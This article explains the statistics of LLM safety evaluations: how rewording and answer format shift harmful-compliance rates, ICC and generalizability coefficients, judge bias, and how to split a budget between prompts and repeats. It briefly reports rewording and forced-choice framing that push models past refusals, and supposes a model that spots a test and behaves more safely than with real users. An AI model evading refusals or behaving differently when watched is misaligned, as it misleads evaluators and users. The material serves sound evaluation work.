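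Scores can change much more when the evaluator searches for the most effective wording. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, complied with 13.1% of harmful requests as first written and 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of the styles tested. The higher figure is closer to the result of an attack than to ordinary variation between users. An evaluator should decide whether to measure attacks or ordinary variation before choosing the rewordings.

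In 2026, a team on ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, spent five days testing a wider range of changes. They used three alignment evaluations: MASK, which tests honesty; APE, which tests whether a model tries to persuade people; and their own sycophancy test. A language model rewrote the prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to changes in tone and framing. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation 4 times.

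The team compared how much scores changed when a prompt was reworded with how much they changed when the same prompt was repeated. Two noisy averages nearly always differ a little, so without this comparison, rewording would appear to have an effect even if it had none. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score more than repetition did. The same was true of most models in MASK and APE, but less clearly.

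When a model gives each of two answers half the time, the average of 4 repeats typically misses the true rate by 25 percentage points, and the average of 20 by 11. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of repeats on both sides, or a correction for the difference.

The team expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but found no clear sign of either. Many scores were already close to 0 or 1, which left little room for movement. The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy. The increase was smaller in more capable models, but that trend came largely from a few weak Llama models. With 26 variations and three evaluations, about four combinations would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so a single striking result needs to be replicated. The effect also doesn't seem to carry over to harmful requests. Zhou and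 colleagues found that indirect or hypothetical framing reduced unsafe compliance in three of the five models they tested.

The project also uses only seven original prompts, two each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy. Twenty repeats measure a model's behaviour on those seven prompts quite well but provide hardly any evidence about honesty or sycophancy in general. The project is better evidence that rewording can matter than it is of how much rewording usually matters.

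### Multiple choice and open answers

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a program can score a letter without a judge. WMDP, for example, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) points out that a WMDP score can show that a model knows an answer, but not whether it would refuse to give that answer if a user asked an open question. The paper cites an experiment in which 14 models consistently refused harmful requests but could be led to comply when the same requests were put in forced-choice form.

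In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much the answer format changes scores. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered 220 matched questions in both formats, once directly and once through a procedure that combined three answers into one. Using the procedure made little difference to the overall results. The table gives the share of answers that were safe or correct, and Gringras calculated the gaps from unrounded figures.

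| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked about 5 to 20 points safer on the three safety tests with open answers than with multiple-choice ones, but less able on MMLU. One possible reason for the sycophancy result is that the multiple-choice version shows the flattering answer next to the independent one, while in the open version the model must write its own. The experiment did not test this explanation.

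The study also can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by reading their letters, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would produce a gap even if the models behaved identically in both formats. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post on the study, Gringras argued that a lenient judge would have raised the scores on the two non-safety tests as well. This is only weak reassurance, because the judge had separate instructions for each test and could have been lenient on one and strict on another. The test of facts about AI also had only ten questions, so the interval for its gap runs from −16 to +15 points.

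The reported gap for BBQ has also changed, from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the October 2026 revision of the paper. The open-ended score was 99.2% in both, and the gap narrowed because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. A blind human check of answers in both formats would help show how much of the remaining gap is real.

The differences between models are harder to explain by a generally lenient judge. On sycophancy, Opus 4.6 gained 32.9 points from the change to open answers and GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9, so first place went from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in the open version. To cause this, the judge would have had to favour one model's style of answer, which is possible because a judge's strictness can depend on the model it is scoring. Llama 4 came last in both formats.

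Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, found a more stable ranking in a test of cultural values rather than safety. They asked twenty models to choose between two legitimate courses of action. Changing the framing shifted the models' scores by more than 20% of the scale but left their order broadly the same. An evaluator who only wants to compare models may therefore be able to use one format, after checking a few models in another. An evaluator who reports the level of a score, such as "below 5%", needs to state the format.

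The order of the options matters even in multiple-choice questions. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. The remedy for a two-option question is to ask it in both orders and average the results. They also cite a comparison at equal cost, in which varying the order improved GPT-4's agreement score slightly more than extra repeats did (62.5% against 60.9%).

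### Building a prompt sample

A prompt sample starts with a written definition of the domain. A definition such as "harmful requests" is too vague. It has to specify which harms and languages to include, whether requests come in one message or over a conversation, and whether users try to disguise what they want. It is best to write the definition before any prompts, because afterwards it is tempting to define the domain as whatever the prompts happen to cover.

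The next step is to divide the domain into categories and draw prompts within each, so that no category is left out by chance. Drawing the same number from each category works well for comparing categories but can distort the overall rate. Suppose model A's 200 requests come from ten categories of 20, and the model complies on average with 8 of the 20 fraud requests and 4 of the other 180. Its overall compliance rate is 6%. If fraud made up 30% of the harmful requests that users send, the rate weighted by use would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2.2%, or about 13.6%. Evaluators outside the company that runs a model can rarely know these shares, so they should at least publish the rate for each category.

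Rewordings should be grouped under the request they came from. Five versions of each of 200 requests make 1,000 prompts, but they provide less information about the domain than 1,000 separate requests would. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, between 12% and 28% of requests succeeded in at least one wording. If the five wordings had failed independently, the figure would have been 26% to 58%. An evaluator who only wants the average rate can give each request one wording at random and use the rest of the budget for new requests. Measuring how much the wording itself matters requires several wordings per request and, for comparison, the same number of repeats of the original.

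Every model should receive the same rewordings, so the evaluator has to prepare them in advance. Language models often refuse to rephrase harmful requests, or they tone them down, which is why Zhou and colleagues used machine translation for three of their four versions. But all three relied on the same Chinese translation software and may share its quirks.

Each rewording also needs a check that it still asks for the same thing. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, automated this check for harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They generated five rewordings for each of 2,000 prompts and kept only rewordings that scored at least 0.60 for similarity of meaning and no more than 0.90 for character overlap. The overlap limit removes versions that barely differ from the original. They also required a mid-range score for apparent risk, to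 keep the prompts harmless but borderline.

Such filters are useful for large sets but can miss a change of purpose. "How do I pick this lock?" and "How do I stop someone picking this lock?" are very similar by most measures but have opposite purposes. A person, or a judge that compares the two requests directly, is more likely to notice the difference. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the judge rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the translated, mixed and paraphrased versions but only 82.4% of the indirect ones, some of which had become abstract questions. Excluding the versions that failed this check lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of complying with at least one version only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes in meaning explain little of that result. However, the same judge also scored the answers, and adding a second judge or a human reviewer would make the check stronger.

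A reworded prompt can also keep its meaning but be unreadable to the model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* warns that a low compliance rate on encoded requests may only mean that the model could not decode them. Encoding harmless requests in the same way and checking whether the model answers them would help distinguish refusals from failures to understand.

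## Computing a reliability coefficient and reading it correctly

The same safety evaluation can produce two quite different reliability coefficients, depending on whether the objects of measurement are prompts or models. A developer who wants a list of requests to fix needs a coefficient over prompts, which measures how consistently one model treats some requests differently from others. A customer choosing between several models needs a coefficient over models, which measures how well the evaluation tells them apart. A high value for one is very little evidence of a high value for the other, so a reliability of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing which objects were measured.

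### One model and many prompts

The intraclass correlation (ICC) over prompts starts from the judge's marks for one model, with 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. It splits their variance into two parts. The between-prompt variance is the variance of the prompts' long-run compliance rates. The within-prompt variance is the variance of repeated marks on the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For a prompt with compliance rate q, it is q(1 − q). The ICC is the between-prompt share:

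ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

This version is called one-way because it groups the marks only by prompt. Everything else that changes from run to run, including the judge's inconsistency, goes into the within-prompt part.

Suppose that model A, in the invented evaluation, complies two-thirds of the time with 18 of the 200 requests and always refuses the other 182. That gives an average of 12 complying answers per run, or 6%. The total variance of the marks is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Each of the 18 borderline requests has a within-prompt variance of 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222, and the rest have none, so the average over all 200 is 0.0200. The remaining 0.0364 is between-prompt variance. The ICC for a single run is therefore 0.0364/0.0564, or 0.65.

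Averaging k runs divides the within-prompt variance by k. With five runs it falls to 0.0040, and the ICC of the averages is 0.0364/0.0404, or 0.90. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Stanford AIMS Lab uses to predict how reliability grows with the length of a test, gives the same result directly from the single-run ICC:

ICC of the average of k runs = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

A single run of model A would miss about 6 of the 18 borderline requests, because each has a one-in-three chance of being refused. Over five runs, a given request has a 0.4% chance of being refused every time, so a developer can rely on five runs to show which requests the model sometimes complies with.

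Of the two extreme models from earlier sections, the one that always fails on the same 12 requests has an ICC of 1, and the one that complies with every request 6% of the time has an ICC of 0. All three models have the same compliance rate and total variance. The second model's ICC is 0 because its prompts have no stable differences in compliance, not because the evaluator measured it badly.

The evaluator has to estimate both variances from a few runs. The variance of the prompts' shares of complying answers overestimates the between-prompt variance on average, because run-to-run noise spreads the shares out further than the true rates. For model A with five runs, the variance of the shares would average 0.0404, although the between-prompt variance is only 0.0364. To correct for this, the evaluator subtracts the estimated within-prompt variance divided by the number of runs. Stanford AIMS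 Lab recommends the same subtraction when estimating how much models differ from each other.

The subtraction can produce a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. Zhu and colleagues follow convention and replace negative estimates with zero. On MT-Bench, this happened to the answer-sampling variance for two of their five models. They point out that the variance may still exist in these cases but was too small to detect beside the other noise.

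### Many models, prompts and judges

A coefficient over models has to deal with more sources of error, because models can differ in which prompts they fail on and in which judges favour them. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for tests with several graders, gives each source its own variance. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to language models scored by other language models. If every model answers the same n_p prompts, and the same n_j judges score each answer n_r times, the generalizability coefficient is

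G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(error)]

σ²(error) = σ²(model × prompt)/n_p + σ²(model × judge)/n_j + σ²(model × prompt × judge)/(n_p n_j) + σ²(residual)/(n_p n_j n_r)

The model-by-prompt term covers cases such as one model being unusually willing to help with fraud and another with hacking. A sample with more fraud requests than usual would then make the first model look worse. The model-by-judge term covers judges who are lenient towards a particular model's style of answer. The three-way term covers a judge's leniency towards one model on one prompt, and the residual is whatever changes when a judge scores the same answer again.

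If a repeat also includes a new answer from the model, the formula needs another term for the variance from sampling answers. As in the equation from Zhu and colleagues, this variance shrinks with the number of prompts and answers but not with the number of judges, because an unlucky answer affects the score from every judge who reads it.

Adding prompts does not shrink the model-by-judge term, so with a single judge G cannot exceed σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × judge)]. The value of this limit depends on which judges the evaluator would consider using. Anand estimated it from 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on benchmarks of general answer quality. For MT-Bench questions, the limit was 0.60 for a judge picked from a pool of nine, which included one deliberately weak judge, and 0.80 for a judge picked from the six current ones.

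### Agreement on rank and agreement on level

The formula for G leaves out differences that shift every model's score equally. A hard prompt raises every model's compliance rate, and a strict judge may do the same, but an equal shift doesn't change the models' order. G therefore measures how well an evaluation would reproduce the models' relative positions. For a claim about the level of a score, such as "below 5%", the error must also include σ²(prompt)/n_p, σ²(judge)/n_j and σ²(prompt × judge)/(n_p n_j).

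The ICC has the same two versions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses both to compare human and machine judges:

ICC for rank = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1) MSE]

ICC for level = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1) MSE + k (MSC − MSE)/n]

Here k judges score n objects. MSR, MSC and MSE are the mean squares (sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom) for the objects, the judges and the residual, respectively.

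Suppose one judge gives four models harmful-compliance rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and a stricter judge gives them 5%, 7%, 9% and 11%. The judges rank the models in the same order and their rates always differ by 3 percentage points, so MSE is 0 and the ICC for rank is 1. MSR is 13.3 and MSC is 18, which makes the ICC for level 0.60. If a release rule required a rate below 5%, two of the models would pass with the first judge and none with the second. The ICC for rank alone would not show this difference.

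### Why one run is not enough

The three invented models with a 6% compliance rate have ICCs of 0, 0.65 and 1, but in a single run they could all produce the same data, 12 marks of 1 and 188 marks of 0.

The same problem arises when several models answer the same prompts. If only model A complies with a certain request, it could have a lasting weakness or the draw could have been unlucky. With one score per model and prompt, the model-by-prompt effect can't be separated from chance. Repeated runs separate the two, because a lasting weakness returns in the next run, unlike most unlucky draws.

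An evaluator can still compute G from a single run by treating the sum as one error term, since both parts shrink as prompts are added. But the evaluator can't predict how much additional repeats would help. They will help a lot if the sum is mostly chance, but only new prompts will help if it is mostly lasting differences.

Each repeat also has to be a new response from the judge. Anand asked each judge to score every answer three times, but the service that passed requests to the judges initially answered 99.8% of the repeated requests with a stored copy of the first response. Measured run-to-run noise was therefore zero, which made every judge look perfectly consistent. Anand detected the fault because he had logged an identifier for each response. Evaluators who find no variation between repeats should probably check for stored responses before trusting the result.

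### The same error with a different coefficient

The standard error of measurement for a compliance rate depends mainly on the procedure and the rate itself, but a reliability coefficient also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If the evaluator draws 200 new requests for each model and runs each request once, Model A's score has an error variance of 0.0564/200 and a standard error of 1.68 percentage points. For simplicity, this example uses the same error for every model, although models that comply more often would have somewhat more.

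| Group of models | Standard deviation of true rates | Standard error of one score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different models | 10 points | 1.68 points | 0.97 |
| Very similar models | 1 point | 1.68 points | 0.26 |

The reliability is 10²/(10² + 1.68²) in the first group and 1²/(1² + 1.68²) in the second. Model A's score is equally precise in both. If true rates and errors follow normal distributions, the scores would put a randomly chosen pair of models in the wrong order about 5% of the time in the first group and about 33% of the time in the second. A coefficient from a group that mixes old, weak models with new ones is therefore a poor guide to comparing two good candidates for release.

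Anand's results show that a question set can have a higher reliability coefficient than another despite a larger standard error. He built one set by keeping the questions that separated systems most widely. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, his figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for this set and 0.23 for questions from MT-Bench. The selected set had the higher coefficient, 0.70 against 0.46, because the systems' scores were spread about three times as widely. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of his four sets.

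Selecting questions this way helps rank models, but it would distort a harmful-compliance rate. The evaluator would drop requests that every model refuses, because they don't separate models, and the average rate on the remaining requests would be higher.

The usual cause of a low coefficient in safety evaluations may well be that most of the models score high. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a G of 0.60 for a dimension called safety calibration, the only dimension below its threshold of 0.80. The paper attributes this to almost all the models scoring near the maximum, not to disagreement among the raters. In that case, replacing the raters would help little. Harder prompts might spread out the scores, if the models really differ.

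The same effect occurs when the objects are answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20, a common coefficient for such data that measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. The paper recommends also computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, where they exist, to find the value a perfect judge would get.

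Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, treated prompts as the objects of measurement and counted the brands that language models named when asked for product recommendations. With five runs, G was 0.96 across 250 questions but 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52) across five versions of a single question about gifts. Five wordings of one question naturally get more similar answers than 250 separate questions, but the run-to-run noise was also larger in the gift data, so the contrast isn't purely an effect of the prompt population. Żatuchin works for a company that sells this kind of audit, and he withdrew the coefficients in the paper's first version after finding that they had come from synthetic data.

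### Does a better score need a higher ICC?

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose using the ICC over prompts to decide whether to replace one AI agent with another. Under their rule, a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. In October 2025, they tested several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on two capability benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which have three levels of difficulty and often require tools such as web search. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. Most models answered each question 64 times, and a language model marked the answers as right or wrong.

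The ICCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, where Mustahsan and colleagues used a random sample of 50 questions. (The paper's summary gives 0.71 as the top of the FRAMES range, but its detailed results include 0.735.) Both models in the table had web search. The last column shows the chance that a model answers a question correctly in one of two runs but not the other. This is twice the within-question variance, calculated from the published ICCs and between-question variances.

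| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
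| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

On GAIA Level 3, the hardest level, two runs of GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o, even though the ICC rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues take that rise as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. The ICC rose because GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its results varied little between questions or between runs, while GPT-5 succeeded on some questions and failed on others. This increased the variance between questions by a larger factor than the variance between runs.

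The FRAMES results show the opposite problem. GPT-5 scored 13.8 points higher than GPT-4o, but its ICC was much lower, so applying the rule would mean rejecting the gain. With 64 runs of 50 questions, run-to-run noise in the difference between the two scores is only about 0.7 points, so GPT-5 was clearly better on those questions. Its lead might be smaller on the rest of FRAMES, because 50 questions are a small sample, but the ICC doesn't measure that risk. If anything, the smaller variance between questions made GPT-5's accuracy estimate more precise, with a narrower 95% interval than GPT-4o's.

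GPT-5 was less consistent on FRAMES, which might matter to someone building a larger system around it. But most of the fall in the ICC occurred because the between-question variance halved, from 0.174 to 0.088, as GPT-5 answered more of the questions correctly. That change alone would have lowered the ICC to about 0.58. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the time limit rather than the models, because Mustahsan and colleagues counted any answer that took more than 120 seconds as wrong.

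The rule would be worse in a safety evaluation. Suppose a developer retrains model A so that it complies with the 18 borderline requests one-third of the time instead of two-thirds. Its harmful-compliance rate halves to 3%. The within-prompt variance is still 0.0200, because 1/3 × 2/3 equals 2/3 × 1/3, but the between-prompt variance falls to 0.0091 and the ICC drops from 0.65 to 0.31. A developer following the rule would distrust the improvement. If the retrained model instead complied with all 18 requests every time, its harmful-compliance rate would rise to 9% and its ICC to 1.

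Mustahsan and colleagues also suggest using the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy, which is sound if both agents answered the same questions. For right-or-wrong marks, equal accuracy means equal total variance, so a higher ICC means less variation within questions. In their illustration, two agents score 73%, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs of the first agent would disagree on 13% of the questions, and two runs of the second on 28%. The within-question variance, which they also recommend reporting, measures this variation directly and works at any level of accuracy.

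Mustahsan and colleagues' estimates also show the bias from using the raw variance of prompt averages. For GPT-5 on GAIA Level 3, the ICC fell from 0.686 with two runs to 0.629 with 64. They describe this as regression to the mean and conclude that an ICC needs 8 to 16 runs to stabilize on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. But their formula doesn't subtract the noise that remains in the prompt averages, which would account for nearly all of the drift. Starting from the 64-run estimate, this noise should raise the ICC to 0.685 with two runs and 0.659 with four, and they report 0.686 and 0.658. If the noise were subtracted, estimates from a few runs would still be imprecise but would no longer be systematically too high.

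### What a low coefficient for overall safety means

Gringras computed a G coefficient for a single overall safety score. His main study covered six models and 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks, which test social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are software that surrounds a model and organises its work. The coefficient estimates how well the models would keep their relative positions on the overall score if different benchmarks and scaffolds were used. The main estimate covers only five models because Gemini 3 Pro had no sycophancy results.

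G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide mainly because there were few models. Even if five models' true scores were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, the true variance could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the variance between them extended more than 100% from the estimate, while his interval for the measurement error extended only about 7%. A coefficient calculated from a few models is therefore much less certain than the measurement error estimated from the same data.

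Gringras's other estimates were similarly unstable. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that tolerates missing data, and 0 with the data from before his exclusions. The lower end of the interval is exactly 0 in every version, probably because of the convention of replacing negative variances with zero.

A coefficient of 0.25 could mean that the evaluation has a lot of random noise or that it combines several distinct traits. Gringras's data mostly support the second explanation. About 59% of the variance among models came from the model-by-benchmark term, meaning that different models did well on different benchmarks. His figures imply that a model's score on one benchmark was typically 7 to 9 points away from what its overall level would predict. With several hundred cases per benchmark, the sampling of prompts and answers would account for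 only about 2 points. The share of non-sycophantic answers ranged from 11% to 49% across models, far too wide a range to be due to chance.

Repeating the study with the same materials would reproduce most of the differences between these profiles, but the profiles don't necessarily reflect underlying traits. Some of the differences may come from the answer format, which affected some models more than others.

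The coefficient also depends on the purpose of the overall score, as it does with fixed and sampled prompts. Gringras treated the four benchmarks as a sample from all the safety benchmarks he might have used, so each model's uneven profile across them counts as error. A company that cares only about these four would treat them as fixed, and the average of each model's profile would become part of its true score. By a rough calculation from his published variances, the coefficient would then be between 0.7 and 0.9, though still based on only five models.

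Gringras concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether to deploy a model. This seems right under either explanation, because a noisy score is unreliable and a score that combines several traits can hide a bad result on sycophancy behind a good one on unnecessary refusals. More prompts and repeats would help if the problem is noise, but if the benchmarks measure distinct traits, each one needs its own score and coefficient. Gringras estimates that tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise G to only 0.51.

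### Errors that leave reliability high

A judge's constant error can even raise the coefficient while making the evaluation less accurate, because the error counts as part of the true score. If model A's judge misreads the refusals to eight other requests as compliance on every run, the measured harmful-compliance rate rises from 6% to 10%. The within-prompt variance is still 0.0200, but the between-prompt variance grows from 0.0364 to 0.0700, so the ICC rises from 0.65 to 0.78.

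The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* made errors of this kind. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. KR-20 stayed at 0.52, the same as for the correct verdicts, because the judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered it to about 0.47. Comparing the judge's verdicts with correct labels revealed the leniency and showed that 25 of its 85 errors were in five of the 130 checklist lines, which the evaluator could then rewrite.

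Changing how judges compare answers can remove one kind of error and introduce another. When Anand asked judges to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, their disagreements about particular systems almost disappeared, and the limit on G for a single judge rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. An evaluator who always showed the new model's answer first would get a very reliable result that favoured the new model. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the remedy is to swap the order of the answers, because a judge with this bias will then give inconsistent verdicts.

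Several judges can also share a bias. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of trained human raters. Combining the models, even by keeping only unanimous verdicts, made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned. Rating teaching quality is very different from judging harmful compliance, and the human raters had watched videos while the models read transcripts, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Anand also found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Five judges from one company therefore provide less evidence than five independent judges would.

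The model under test can also cause a constant error. Suppose model A recognises the 200 requests as a test, perhaps from their style, and is more careful than usual. It complies with 6% of them but would comply with 15% of similar requests from real users. If it recognises the test every time, each repeat will give a result close to 6%, and an ICC or G computed from those runs will not distinguish model A from a model that behaves the same way everywhere. If it recognises the test in only some runs, some of the effect will appear as within-prompt variance, but the evaluator will not be able to tell it apart from ordinary sampling noise.

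To find such an error, an evaluator must change the conditions that might trigger it. The evaluator could rewrite the requests to look like ordinary messages, or place them within realistic conversations, and compare the compliance rates. A higher rate in the realistic version would be a warning sign, but not proof, that the model had recognised the test, because new wording or context can also affect compliance on its own. Applying the same changes to harmless requests would help show whether the changes make the model more willing to answer in general.

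## How many prompts and repeats to run, and what zero failures show

An evaluator who can score 1,000 answers could send 1,000 different requests once each or 200 requests five times each. The 1,000 different requests give a much more precise score for harmful requests in general. Repeats are better for other purposes, such as finding requests that a model refuses only some of the time. Under either plan, if a model refuses every request, its true failure rate could be zero or just too low to show up in 1,000 answers.

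### The standard error of an average score

Suppose an evaluator sends n prompts to a model k times each. Averaging over k runs divides the within-prompt variance by k, and averaging over n prompts divides both variances by n. For sampled prompts, the variance of the score is therefore

σ²(between)/n + σ²(within)/(nk)

If the claim covers only the prompts tested, just the second term remains:

σ²(within)/(nk)

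The standard error is the square root of the variance. The table uses model A's variances from the previous section, 0.0364 between prompts and 0.0200 within prompts.

| Design | Standard error, fixed prompts | Standard error, sampled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one run | 1.00 points | 1.68 points |
| 200 prompts, five runs | 0.45 points | 1.42 points |
| 200 prompts, unlimited runs | 0 points | 1.35 points |
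| 1,000 prompts, one run | 0.45 points | 0.75 points |

When the prompts are a sample, running the same 200 requests four more times narrows the 95% interval around model A's 6% from about ±3.3 points to ±2.8. Spending the same money on 800 new requests narrows it to ±1.5.

The standard error for sampled prompts is the standard deviation of the n prompt averages divided by √n. This includes both sources of variation, so an evaluator doesn't need to know the two variances, and one run is enough. The standard error for fixed prompts requires at least two runs.

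A common mistake is to treat 200 prompts with five runs each as 1,000 independent trials. For a score p from n prompts with k runs each, this gives a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/(nk)], or 0.75 points for model A. That is about half the correct standard error for sampled prompts, but larger than the correct 0.45 points for fixed prompts.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this formula, although they also give the correct variance for sampled prompts. They ran GPT-5 on the 26 hardest GAIA questions 64 times each. The formula would give a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points for these results, but their published interval is about ±16 points, which matches the spread of the question averages.

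The ICC over prompts shows how much information the repeats add. For sampled prompts, n prompts with k runs each are worth as much as this number of prompts run once:

effective number = nk / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

Model A's ICC is 0.65, so its 1,000 answers to 200 prompts are worth about 279 answers to different prompts.

### Dividing the budget

If the total number of answers is fixed at B, the variance for sampled prompts becomes σ²(between)/n + σ²(within)/B. Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the answers between prompts and repeats, and it shrinks as the number of prompts, n, grows. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using as many prompts as possible before adding repeats. In their example, 100 prompts with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 prompts with 40 runs each.

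The example assumes that the between-prompt variance is five times the within-prompt variance. This ratio is higher than in the paper's main GAIA and FRAMES results, where ICCs of 0.30 to 0.77 correspond to ratios of about 0.4 to 3.4. At those ratios, the reduction would still be between 61% and 67%, so the paper's advice holds.

Repeats become more attractive when new prompts are expensive. An evaluator may have to pay an expert to write a request about a dangerous pathogen, while another answer to an existing request costs only computing time. The best number of runs is then roughly

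k = √[(cost of a prompt / cost of an answer) × σ²(within)/σ²(between)]

If a new prompt costs 20 times as much as generating and scoring an answer, this gives about three runs per prompt for model A. For the price of 200 prompts run once, the evaluator could run 182 prompts three times, which reduces the standard error only from 1.68 to 1.54 points.

Repeats are also the only way to reduce noise when the prompts are fixed. Even an evaluator who mainly needs new prompts should probably run some prompts twice, to learn how much of the noise comes from variation in the model's answers to the same prompt.

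Running more prompts or repeats does not reduce the error from choosing a particular judge. Suppose model A's long-run compliance rate in the invented evaluation varies across suitable judges with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one judge picked at random, the standard error for 1,000 sampled prompts rises from 0.75 to 1.25 points. Dividing the same 1,000 answers among four judges lowers it to 0.90 without extra judgments. A standard deviation of 1 point is not unrealistically large, since Larsen's two judges differed by 2.7 points on the same answers.

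Anand calculated the trade-off between judges and questions for evaluations that rank models. On MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, two judges and 30 questions gave the same generalizability coefficient (0.75) as one judge and 77 questions. No number of questions was enough to reach 0.80 with one judge.

Better judging instructions can save more than either. Anand compared a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers for some questions. With the same questions, systems and judges, switching to MT-Bench's instructions cut the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 from 18 to 3. The saving in a safety evaluation could be quite different, but it seems worth testing the instructions before paying for a large panel.

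### Labelling each prompt

Some evaluators want to know which prompts a model refuses, as well as its overall refusal rate. Larsen examined how many answers per prompt this takes, using his 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B. He treated the most common label among the 20 as correct, drew a few of the answers at random, and checked whether their most common label matched. He then did the same separately for each temperature, with five answers per prompt. The table shows how often the labels matched.

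| Answers drawn | All temperatures | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

These percentages are too high because the answers drawn also helped to set the reference label. Larsen notes that the 100% values are guaranteed by the method, but the overlap also inflates the values for smaller draws. Suppose a model complies with a request exactly half the time, so neither label is correct. The majority of three answers drawn from a set of five would match that set's majority 81% of the time, but would match the majority of five new answers only half the time.

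A single answer is also less reliable on the difficult prompts than the overall percentages suggest. In this analysis, 68% of the prompts received the same label all 20 times, so any single answer matched the most common label. On the other 32%, a single answer missed the most common label about 23% of the time.

Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. He suggests that evaluators who can collect only one answer per prompt should report an error rate of about 8%. That figure applies to individual prompt labels and would be misleading as an error bar on a compliance rate, because many of the wrong labels cancel each other out.

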